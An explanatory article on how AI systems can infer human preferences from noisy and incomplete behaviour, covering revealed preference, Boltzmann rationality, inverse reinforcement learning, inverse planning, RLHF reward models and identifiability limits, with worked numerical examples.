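# Inferring What People Want from What They Do: Preferences Behind Noisy and Partial Behaviour

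## Why can't an AI read what people want directly from what they do?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what that person does. Economists have worked on it since the 1930s, mostly to explain what shoppers buy. AI researchers took it up later because a machine meant to help people needs some way to find out what would count as help, and much of the evidence it can get is behaviour. But what people do can easily fail to reflect what they want, even when they are trying as hard as they can. The match between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo is a good example.

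Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go, lost four of five games to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that Lee at least once played a move that made his defeat certain, and that AlphaGo could at least sometimes detect this. Russell thinks Lee wanted to win but could not compute the move he needed, so it would be wrong to infer from his play that he wanted to lose.

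Discussing the same match on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell traced the observer's mistake to the assumption that Lee is perfectly rational. Under that assumption, the only explanation for Lee's losing moves is that he was trying to lose, a conclusion the moves alone don't force.

Lee chose the losing move deliberately, but he didn't see that it would lose. A father teaching his daughter the game might play the same move because it loses, so that she can have her first win. Someone who looks only at the board cannot tell whether the player wanted to lose, and needs other evidence, such as what the player says afterward. After the first game, Lee told reporters that he was very surprised and had never thought he would lose (*In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*, The Christian Science Monitor). How far such evidence should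 shift an observer's view is a question of probability that needs a separate calculation.

Even "he wanted to win" may be too simple. According to *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, a post about Lee's memoir on the blog Blue Roof Politics, he won the fourth game with a move designed to make the program miscalculate, which he would not have played against a human. He felt that he had cheated. In the fifth game he avoided that kind of play, and lost. If the account is right, Lee knowingly gave up an approach that had just worked, even though he did not want to lose, because he cared how he won. An observer that considers only two possible aims, winning and losing, cannot represent that preference.

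The same puzzle arises with the machine player. Russell notes that when AlphaGo's search finds a winning strategy for the opponent, the program picks its moves more or less at random. It assumes the opponent will play perfectly, so it finds nothing to gain from a tricky move. To a spectator, it looks as if AlphaGo has given up, even though its training rewarded only winning.

### Preferences, choices and the link between them

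A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, whether or not a given choice reflects it. A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. Lee could therefore choose a move that lost even though he preferred winning to losing.

Russell defines a preference as the ranking a person would give two possible future lives after seeing a film of each and experiencing it in compressed form. A school-leaver who picks "librarian" over "coal miner" is choosing between two labels, with little idea of what either life would be like, so the choice is at best indirect evidence of that ranking.

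To compute with preferences, researchers write them as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, higher for better. Economists call it a utility function. It describes people's behaviour as if they calculated with these numbers, without claiming that they do. In an interview with Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell gives the example of a finger coming towards an eye. The eyelid shuts without any weighing of costs and benefits, but it shuts just as it would if the brain had weighed them.

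The remaining piece is the choice model, the assumed link between preferences and behaviour, including how the person errs. Given a reward function and a choice model, one can predict what a person will do. Inferring the reward function from behaviour is difficult because the observer sees only the behaviour. A Go player who wants to win but can't see far enough ahead may make the same move as one who wants to lose and sees everything. It is disputed whether unlimited observation would distinguish the two. Russell's argument on this question uses an imaginary Garry Kasparov who wants to lose at chess.

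### Revealed preference

The simplest choice model is that people choose what they prefer. The economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory now known as revealed preference from this idea in 1938. He wanted to explain consumer demand without relying on utility, which nobody could observe, so he proposed starting from observable purchases.

In revealed preference theory, a shopper's purchases show what she prefers only if they are consistent with one another. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the first. Her choices are inconsistent if she buys the second on another day when she could have afforded the first.

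Suppose a shopper is choosing between a basket of six apples and two cheeses and a basket of two apples and four cheeses. In week one, everything costs $2 apiece and she has $16. The apple basket costs $16 and the cheese basket $12, and she buys the apple basket. In week two, apples cost $1, cheeses cost $4, and she has $18. She spends it all on the cheese basket, which breaks the rule because she could have bought the apple basket for $14. If apples had instead gone up to $4, with cheeses still at $2 and her budget still $16, the apple basket would have cost $28. Buying the cheese basket would then have been consistent with her first choice, because she couldn't have afforded the apple basket.

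A stronger version of the requirement also rules out longer cycles of preference. Russell explains why to Carroll using pizzas. Someone who prefers sausage to plain, pineapple to sausage, and plain to pineapple would pay a little for each swap, and after three payments would have back the plain pizza they started with.

If the choices pass these tests, then according to the theory we can recover a ranking of the baskets such that the person acts as if they always choose the highest-ranked one they can afford. The ranking doesn't show how much better one basket is than another, or how the person would rank baskets that the prices never made them choose between.

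The more serious limitation for an AI is that consistent choices can still be mistaken. A Go player who falls into the same trap in every game is perfectly consistent, so revealed preference implies that he wants to fall into it. When choices do conflict, as the shopper's did, the theory can detect the conflict but can't identify which week she made a mistake, or whether she just stopped liking apples. In Carroll's interview, Russell interprets the experiments as showing that people rank outcomes fairly consistently but depart from the other axioms of rational choice. So a person can do well on the consistency test and still choose badly by their own standards.

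To help people, an AI has to know whether a purchase was a mistake. Forecasting demand doesn't require this, because if shoppers always misjudge the price of ink, a printer seller can rely on them to do so again next year.

### Where choice and preference come apart

The gaps are ordinary ones.

- Random slips. Someone who drinks decaffeinated coffee is in a hurry and takes the wrong jar.
- Limited foresight. A family buys the cheapest printer without working out what three years of ink will cost.
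- False beliefs. A commuter sprints for the 8:10, which the railway cancelled an hour ago.
- Momentary temptation. A woman who means to be asleep by eleven watches one more episode.
- Options the person never had. A man in a village with no railway drives to work every day.
- Facts the observer cannot see. A shopper fills a trolley with cat food, and the cat belongs to a neighbour who is in hospital.

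Limited foresight is by far the hardest of these to escape, because nobody could calculate the best way to act over a whole lifetime. Russell estimates that a human life involves about twenty trillion motor commands. To show how hard it would be to choose the best sequence of them, he imagines a computer at the limits of physics, a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest real one, listing every possible sequence of English words. After a year, it would have got no further than the eleven-word sequences.

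People can also be wrong about their own tastes. Someone may be certain they hate durian, a fruit that some people love and others find foul-smelling, and avoid it all their life without trying it. An observer who sees only the avoidance would infer a dislike that may not exist.

Anger, like temptation, can make people act against what they want. Russell describes a mother who slaps her ten-year-old and regrets it at once. A machine that took the slap as a sign of a settled wish to hurt the child would be badly wrong about her. But he also points out that strong feeling can be informative. If she is furious because the child won't do her homework, her fury is decent evidence of how much she wants the girl to do well at school. An observer who understands what caused a lapse can therefore still learn something about the person from it.

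People can also have options that they never consider. Russell remarks that while he is typing a sentence, it never occurs to him to abandon it for an online rap course or to burn down the house for the insurance. People act within nested commitments, such as finishing a sentence, a chapter and a book, and consider only the few actions that fit. Some of the options Russell neglects might well be better, but it would be a mistake to conclude that he had weighed and rejected them.

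The first four items on the list are noise in a broad sense, because the preference influenced the behaviour but something distorted the signal. The village and the cat food are cases of partiality, where part of what the observer needs is missing from the record even though nobody made a mistake.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Random slips average out over repeated observations, so a month of watching the coffee drinker will show that using the wrong jar is a rare exception. The printer purchase is different because a family that overlooks running costs will overlook them again with the next printer, and probably with the car. This is a systematic bias, an error that recurs in one direction, and an observer can correct for it only by knowing it is there. Watching the man in the village drive for ten more years would not show how he feels about trains. To learn that,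 someone would have to ask him or open a station and see whether he uses it.

Real behaviour is often both noisy and partial. The man running for the train doesn't know it has been cancelled. A bystander who hasn't heard either sees nothing odd, while one who has heard, but doesn't realise the man hasn't, may decide that he is running for exercise. Lee's moves were noisy because he couldn't search far enough, and partial because the stones don't show the lines he considered and rejected, or his scruple about the fourth game.

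### Why the inference matters for AI

Russell argues that we can't avoid these difficulties by telling the machine what to do, because people cannot write their objectives down completely and correctly. A capable machine pursuing an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever the objective left out. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles he proposes instead. The machine's sole objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

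On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell counts as behaviour everything that people do and have done, including what they have written and filmed, and even a failure to answer a question. Requests are behaviour too, so asking people what they want does not solve the problem. Someone at a petrol station in the desert, 250 miles from the nearest town, might ask for coffee when the station has none. A machine that took the request literally would set off across the desert to find some. But the person asked because they believed the station had coffee, and would settle for tea. What people say they want is good evidence, often better than a silent choice, but it is also affected by their false beliefs and limited foresight.

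Another shortcut is to ignore preferences and train the AI to imitate people. Imitation has the advantage of requiring no theory of how people err, but it reproduces their errors. A perfect copy of Lee would play Lee's losing moves, and a perfect copy of the angry mother would slap the child. A machine that learns preferences doesn't have to share them or act like the people it learns from. In Russell's example, a domestic robot cooks no meat for the vegetarian household it lives in, but will cook meat for the neighbours when they borrow the robot for a dinner party.

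But inference improves on copying only if the choice model is roughly right. A copy of Lee would play about as well as Lee, whereas an assistant that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose and help him lose.

So the AI needs a model of how people choose that accounts for their errors. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell suggests building one by starting with decisions so easy that hardly anyone gets them wrong. If a person chooses a thousand dollars over a lump of coal, the AI can safely infer that they prefer the money. These choices give the AI a starting point, but they are also the ones people need least help with. Lee, for example, could spot a win in one move by himself. Working from the easy cases to the hard ones is a task for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour.

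## How does an AI turn choices into an estimate of preferences?

Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, or something close to it. The AI lists things the person might want, works out how likely the person's behaviour would be under each, and raises the probability of those that better predict the behaviour.

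1. Propose candidate reward functions. Each is a hypothesis about what the person wants.
2. Give each candidate a prior, the probability it has before the observer sees any choices.
3. Use a choice model to calculate how likely the observed choices would be if that candidate were correct. This number is the likelihood.
4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities, and they serve as the priors when the next choice comes in.

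To apply these steps to Lee Sedol's losing move with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with a 1% probability that Lee wanted to lose. Suppose also that a player who wanted to lose would make such a move 90% of the time, and that a player of Lee's strength who wanted to win would make it by mistake 5% of the time. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.009 for wanting to lose and 0.0495 for wanting to win, so the probability that he wanted to lose rises from 1% to about 15%. Suppose he then tells reporters that he never expected to lose, as Lee did after the first game. If 90% of players who had tried to win would say this, and 30% of players who had thrown the game would, the probability falls to about 6%.

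If the observer assumes that Lee is perfectly rational, the 5% becomes zero. The probability that he wanted to lose then rises to 100% and stays there, whatever he tells reporters.

The calculation also depends on which hypotheses are listed. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among those hypotheses, so Lee's scruple about how he won gets no probability if nobody has listed it.

### The noisy-rationality formula

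The 5% and the 90% were guesses. To avoid guessing a new number for every situation, researchers use a general choice model, and by far the most common is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. On this model, the probability that a person takes option a is proportional to exp(β × V(a)). With two options, a and b, that means

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / [exp(β × V(a)) + exp(β × V(b))]

and each further option adds a term to the bottom line. V(a) is the value of option a to the person, according to the reward function under consideration. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets, which keeps every term positive and makes better options disproportionately more likely. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person takes the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) puts the range, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*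 (2024), β runs from zero, where choice is completely random, to infinity, where the person always takes the best option.

A diner is choosing between a vegetarian dish and a meat dish. She values one of them one unit more than the other, and the observer gives each dish a 50% prior probability of being the one she prefers. At β = 1, she orders the vegetarian dish 73% of the time if she prefers it, since e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and 27% of the time if she prefers the meat dish.

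She orders the vegetarian dish. The equal priors cancel, so the probability that she prefers it is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. If she orders it three times in a row, the probability rises to 0.73³/(0.73³ + 0.27³), or 95%. At β = 5, a single order raises it to 99%.

| Assumed β | Probability that she prefers the vegetarian dish after one order | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
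| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

Each vegetarian order multiplies the odds by exp(β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5. A meat order divides them by the same factor, so one of each returns the observer's estimate to 50%.

The assumed reliability therefore determines how strongly one choice counts as evidence, and the observer has to assume something about it before the diner orders. An observer who picks too high a β will be overconfident. If the diner has a β of 1 and the observer assumes 5, the observer will be 99% sure of her preference after one order but wrong 27% of the time.

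The prior matters most when choices are unreliable. Suppose the observer knows that nine in ten customers of this restaurant prefer meat. One vegetarian order then raises the probability that she prefers the vegetarian dish from 10% to only 23% at β = 1, but to 94% at β = 5.

A "one-unit" preference has no meaning without a value for β, because β and the values always appear multiplied together. A diner with β = 5 and a one-unit preference orders exactly like one with β = 1 and a five-unit preference, so no number of orders can tell them apart.

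### Where the formula comes from

The core of noisy rationality comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). His choice axiom requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If a diner picks curry three times as often as steak from a menu of two, that ratio must hold when the restaurant adds fish. Each option therefore has a fixed positive weight, and people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. Noisy rationality adds the assumption that the weight is exp(β × V).

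In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula another way, in work on choices such as where to live. In his random utility models, every option has a value plus a random disturbance, and the person always takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel (or double exponential) distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choices obey the formula exactly. Economists call the result the multinomial logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as the same distribution as the Boltzmann model in AI.

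McFadden's version doesn't specify what the disturbance is. It could be a mistake, as when the diner misreads the menu, or a real influence on what she wants that the observer can't see, such as a cold evening that makes her want the stew. If she orders meat one time in four, both explanations fit the formula and predict her orders equally well. But an assistant should check a meat order with her if it thinks the order is a mistake, and bring the stew if it thinks she wants it.

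*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a more recent justification in AI. It assumes that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that assumption, and the paper selects the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most random, on the grounds that any other would add assumptions about how the person chooses. That pattern is the noisy-rationality formula, and the size of the shortfall determines β. For the diner, β = 1 means losing 0.27 units per meal on average, and β = 5 means losing less than 0.01.

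I find this argument convincing only for an observer who knows nothing else about the person.

If the observer knows, for example, that a family always overlooks running costs, the same reasoning requires adding that fact as a further constraint, and the simple formula no longer describes the resulting pattern.

Luce's axiom can give poor predictions when options resemble one another. Suppose the restaurant lists its steak twice, once with chips and once with fries. At β = 1, the model now predicts that a diner who prefers the vegetarian dish will order it only 58% of the time instead of 73%, although nothing of substance has changed. One vegetarian order now implies a 79% probability that the diner prefers that dish, up from 73%. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that this is a serious problem in robotics, where the options are possible movements of an arm and nearly every movement has countless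 near-copies. The paper proposes a model that accounts for similarity between movements. In the paper's tests, this model predicted human decisions better and recovered known reward functions more accurately in simulation.

### From single choices to sequences

A driver leaves the motorway because of where the exit leads. To infer preferences from such behaviour, researchers describe the situation as a Markov decision process: a set of states (such as places on a map), the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the expected future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

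Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. To pick one, they looked for the reward function that makes the person's actions beat the next-best actions by the widest margin. They also penalised large rewards, which favours simple answers with rewards in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

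Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call this approach elegant but note two drawbacks. It needs a good estimate of the optimal policy, which is hard to get if the person rarely visits some states. And in some problems, every action has an equally good alternative, so there is no margin to widen.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), dropped the assumption of perfect behaviour and kept all the candidate reward functions, assigning each a probability. They applied the noisy-rationality formula to each step, using the long-run value of each action, and multiplied the resulting probabilities. The long-run value is calculated as if the person will act perfectly from the next step onwards, so the model describes someone who may make a mistake now but plans as if she will never make another.

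The prior can encode knowledge about the kind of task. If most states probably don't matter to the person, the prior can favour rewards near zero. If the person is heading for a goal, the prior can favour low rewards in nearly all states and high rewards in a few. When the prior favours rewards near zero and the person's optimal policy is fully known, the most probable reward function is the one Ng and Russell's method would return.

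A problem with a thousand states has a thousand rewards to estimate, and no computer could list every combination of values. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm samples reward functions by a random walk. It starts from an arbitrary reward function, changes one reward slightly, and compares the posterior probabilities of the old and new functions. It always accepts a change that raises the probability, but only sometimes accepts one that lowers it. For example, it accepts a change that halves the probability half the time. After enough steps, the walk has spent time on each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability.

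A machine can use the average of the sampled reward functions to choose its actions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that acting optimally for this average gives the smallest expected loss, given the probabilities the machine assigns to the person's possible reward functions.

The Bayesian method was tested on simulated agents in random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Some agents had not finished learning the task, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did, and the behaviour it produced scored better on those rewards. But the agents were designed to be nearly competent. The first group had come reasonably near the best policy, and the planners looked only slightly less far ahead than the task required. Inferring preferences is harder when people make larger mistakes, as when a family ignores three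 years of ink costs.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that the original method made only a small but consistent improvement on whatever reward function it started from. Their own version also puts a prior on β and estimates it along with the rewards. In the diner's case, an observer who initially thinks β = 1 and β = 5 equally likely, then sees two vegetarian orders and one meat order, would become 97% sure that β is 1, because a diner with β = 5 hardly ever switches. In experiments, they used the inferred preferences to find policies that served the simulated agent better than its own behaviour had. This is the advantage over imitation that was needed in Lee's case, though here the researchers had built the agent and knew how it erred.

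### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the formula to whole routes instead of single turns. They describe a route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The algorithm finds a weight for each feature, positive if drivers like it and negative if they don't. The reward of a route is the sum of each feature's value times its weight, and the probability of a route is proportional to exp(reward). There is no separate β because multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it.

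1. Start with any weights.
2. Compute how a noisily rational driver with these weights would behave, and add up the features of the roads she would be expected to use.
3. Compare these totals with those of the real driver.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that the real driver encounters more often than predicted, and lower the weight of any that she encounters less often.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the totals match.

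A driver has two ways home, one with no left turns and one with two. In ten trips she takes the route without turns eight times, so she averages 0.4 left turns per trip. The algorithm starts with a weight of zero on left turns, which makes the routes equally likely and predicts an average of one turn per trip. That is 0.6 too many, so the algorithm lowers the weight to −0.6, and the predicted average falls to 0.46. The next adjustment lowers the weight to −0.66 and the prediction to 0.42. The weight eventually settles at −0.69, where the predicted average matches the driver's.

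A real city has too many routes to list, so step 2 needs a shortcut. The program works backwards from the destination, giving each junction a total that covers all the routes from there to the destination. Each turn's share of its junction's total is the probability that the driver takes it. The program then works forwards from the starting point, using these probabilities to calculate how often she would use each road on average.

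If the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of these features, then behaviour with the same totals earns the same reward, even if the algorithm has the weights wrong. This guarantees only a performance as good as the driver's own, mistakes included. To improve on her, a navigation system would have to rely on the estimated weights to plan the best route.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the researchers described each route by 22 features. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, and for 53% of trips it shared at least 90%. Predicting the fastest route gave 72% and 43% on the same two measures.

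The next-best method, which scored 78% and 51%, applied noisy rationality turn by turn, as Ramachandran and Amir had. So most of the gain came from learning the drivers' weights at all, and relatively little from the choice between the two formulas. The test measured how well the weights predicted routes. Nobody had an independent record of the drivers' preferences to check the weights against.

The two versions do disagree in principle. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The turn-by-turn model splits drivers evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The proportions can differ on the way back. Ziebart and colleagues consider the unequal split a defect because equally good routes should be equally likely, and their model gives each a third. But if the two routes that share a road are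 nearly identical, giving each a third repeats the problem of the duplicated steak, and 50–25–25 looks more sensible. Which model is right depends on whether drivers compare whole routes or decide at each junction, which can't be settled mathematically.

### Inverse planning

Psychologists have used the same calculation to explain how people infer one another's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that an onlooker has a rough model of how people plan and uses it in reverse to work back from actions to goals. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. An onlooker might think she has changed her mind about where to go, or has just finished an errand and is off to the next.

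To test this, they showed people animations of figures moving through simple mazes towards possible goals. Their model gives the figure a penalty for each step, so the figure tends to take the shortest path but sometimes deviates from it. After every step, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. If the figure walks past a gap in a wall that leads to one goal, that goal becomes less probable, because a figure heading there would probably have gone through.

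The three experiments asked people to judge a figure's goal while it was still moving, to judge what its goal had been earlier, and to predict what it would do next. The researchers compared several versions of the model. In some, the figure could change its goal on the way, and in others it could have a subgoal to visit first. They also included a simple rule based on the figure's recent motion, to see whether people needed to reason about plans.

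Baker and colleagues report that models of this kind predicted people's judgments with surprising quantitative accuracy, and conclude that human goal inference is approximately rational, at least for these simple displays. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had already found in *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (2005) that an earlier version fitted adults' predictions.

These results suggest that onlookers assume other people are noisily rational, but they don't show whether people actually choose that way. An AI that copied human observers perfectly would inherit their assumptions and presumably misjudge the same people. The model also assumed that every figure in the mazes knew the whole layout, which left out one of the main difficulties with real behaviour. Interpreting the behaviour of someone running for a cancelled train would require a model that includes false beliefs. Baker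 and colleagues discuss this extension but did not test it in these experiments.

### Reward models for language models

The formula's largest practical use is in training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, a neural network that scores an answer to a given prompt. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

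The link between scores and picks is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is noisy rationality with exactly two options. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier formula by exp(β × V(a)) gives

P(annotator picks a over b) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (score of a − score of b))]

When β = 1 and one answer scores one unit higher than the other, the annotator picks it 73% of the time, just as the diner orders her preferred dish. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' picks as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the annotator's pick. This penalty is 0.31 if the network scored the chosen answer one unit higher and 1.31 if it scored it one unit lower. In the second case, training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

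Standard reward model training uses only part of the Bayesian method. It usually produces one set of scores that fits the data well, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's method keeps many candidate sets and their probabilities. A standard reward model therefore doesn't directly show which scores are based on little evidence.

The formula also converts agreement among annotators into strength of preference. Suppose two answers differ only by an obvious typo, and 99% of annotators pick the clean one. The fitted gap between the answers is 4.6 units. Now suppose two other answers give different doses of a medicine, one of them dangerous, but the error is hard to spot and only 55% of annotators pick the safe answer. The fitted gap is 0.2. The annotators surely care more about the dose than about the typo, but the model is fitted only to their picks, so it records the easier comparison as the stronger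 preference.

Research in 2026 still starts from the formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decision-making for this purpose, and notes that standard approaches treat β as fixed. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) continues Luce's effort to ground the model in axioms. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that uses no separate reward model, fits the chatbot itself to the same Bradley-Terry probabilities. This work does not show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google used for their current models, so it is uncertain how much the laboratories rely on the formula.

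Two papers criticize the fixed β more openly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* grants that the formula is useful but argues that accurate inference needs richer models of limited human reasoning. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a smaller fix, which keeps the formula but adjusts β to how reliable each comparison is. If an annotator probably picked an answer because it sounded confident, a lower β makes that pick count for less. The developer then has to know which comparisons to distrust, which can't be learned from the picks alone.

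## How much can a small and incomplete record of choices reveal?

In the restaurant example, three vegetarian orders in a row made the observer 95% sure which dish the diner preferred. But the observer already knew that the diner's β was 1 and that she valued one dish exactly one unit above the other, and only had to infer which dish it was. On those assumptions, seven vegetarian orders and three meat orders would make the observer 98% sure. An observer who knows neither β nor how much more the diner values one dish can conclude much less from the same ten orders.

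### Seven choices out of ten

The orders give direct evidence about one number, the natural logarithm of the odds that she orders the vegetarian dish, called the log-odds. Under noisy rationality, the log-odds equals β times the difference in value between the dishes. It is positive if she prefers the vegetarian dish, negative if she prefers the meat, and zero if she is indifferent.

1. The observed odds are 7 to 3, so the estimated log-odds are ln(7/3), or 0.85.
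2. The standard error, the typical size of the error that luck produces, is the square root of 1/7 + 1/3, or 0.69.
3. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.5 to 2.2. If observers calculated such intervals for many diners, roughly 95% of the intervals would contain the diner's true log-odds.

The interval includes zero and some negative numbers, so ten orders don't settle even which dish she prefers. A diner who chose by coin toss would split ten orders at least as unevenly as seven to three 34% of the time. An observer who initially thought every ordering rate equally likely would now be 89% sure that she prefers the vegetarian dish. That is sure enough to suggest a dinner, but not to take meat off her menu permanently.

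| Record | Estimated log-odds | 95% interval | Ordering rates in that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | −0.5 to 2.2 | 38% to 90% |
| 28 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.2 to 1.5 | 54% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 60% to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 67% to 73% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many choices. The observer needs many more choices when they are split almost evenly. If she orders the vegetarian dish 55% of the time, the observer needs nearly 400 orders before the interval excludes zero. Often that doesn't matter, because someone with a weak preference loses little from a wrong guess. But a rate near 50% can also come from a strong preference and a low β, as with the annotators who could hardly tell the safe dose of medicine from the dangerous one.

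The calculation fails if she orders the vegetarian dish ten times out of ten, because it then divides by zero. The observer can still say that a diner who orders it less than 74% of the time would choose it ten times in a row with a probability below 5%. The calculation also treats the ten orders as independent. If she placed them all in the week after a dentist pulled her tooth, the soreness could have affected every order, so together they provide closer to one order's worth of evidence than ten.

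### What even a perfect chooser leaves open

Even if a person never made a mistake, more data would not remove every doubt about what they want. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish doubts that a better experiment could remove from doubts that only concern how the observer writes the rewards down.

Adding the same constant to the value of every option doesn't change what a person chooses. A diner who values curry at 3 and steak at 2 orders exactly like one who values them at −7 and −8, so an observer can't tell whether she likes the food or is choosing the less bad dish. If she could also leave, staying to order the curry would show that she prefers it to leaving, but adding a constant to all three values still wouldn't change her choice.

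Similarly, multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decision, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. When choices are noisy, the observer also can't tell a larger scale from a higher β, as in the diner's case. This ambiguity is harmless when an assistant serves one person, but it matters when the assistant has to choose between two people. Suppose one colleague takes the window seat nine times in ten and another takes it six times in ten. The first may care more about the view, or may pay more attention when choosing a seat.

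Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments on a perfect chooser can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which would mean the person cares about nothing. They add that any method guaranteed to recognise such a person would have to misread some people who do care.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way to give a learning machine extra rewards as guidance without changing which behaviour is best. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

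γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight on rewards one step later.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on that work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the idea with a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions to a goal. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, and γ is 1. Suppose a trainer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Riding one position forward and back now gives 2 and then −1, so the bicycle does better by shuttling back and forth forever than by finishing. Subtracting 3 for every move backwards fixes this. A round trip then totals −2, as it did originally, and every route from the first position to the goal gains the same 9 points, so the best behaviour is the same with and without the extra rewards.

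An observer who sees the bicycle head for the goal can't tell a wish to arrive from a liking for each step closer and a matching dislike of each step back. Random errors don't help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping changes the values of all the actions in a given state by the same amount, so a noisy chooser's probabilities stay the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a single environment, an observer who knows β can determine everything apart from shaping and the rewards of situations the person never reaches.

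### Watching the same person somewhere else

A woman with β = 1 climbs the stairs to a third-floor café 73% of the time and otherwise sits in the lobby, so climbing is worth one unit more to her than sitting. She may value the exercise at one unit and not care about the café, or she may dislike the climb by one unit and value the coffee at two. These explanations differ only by potential shaping, with a potential of two on the café.

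The difference becomes visible on a day when she knows the café is closed. She will still climb 73% of the time if she does it for the exercise, but only 27% if she does it for the coffee. The observer could also watch someone with the same tastes who gives the future half as much weight. With the café open, that person would climb 73% of the time for the exercise and 50% for the coffee.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this in general for noisy choosers whose β the observer knows. In one environment, the observer can assign any long-run values to the states and still find rewards that reproduce the behaviour exactly. With 1,000 states and four actions in each, there are 4,000 rewards to find, but behaviour supplies only 3,000 independent numbers because the four choice probabilities in each state must add up to one. Observing a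 second environment, or a second discount factor, fixes the rewards up to an added constant, provided that the change alters what the actions lead to in enough different ways.

The proof assumes that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly, but in practice the observer has to estimate them from a limited number of choices. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated behaviour can become large errors in the rewards if the two environments are too alike. Suppose the café's only change is to improve its coffee from 2 units to 2.2. The coffee drinker then chooses coffee 77% of the time instead of 73%, and the observer would need more than 500 visits to detect the change reliably.

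Amin and Singh consider perfectly rational agents and an experimenter who can rearrange the environment. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and the path often passes through square y, so the agent may value only x, or y as well. Its behaviour in a second maze shows that it values y. In another, it prefers y when reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most four, which shows how much it values y relative to x.

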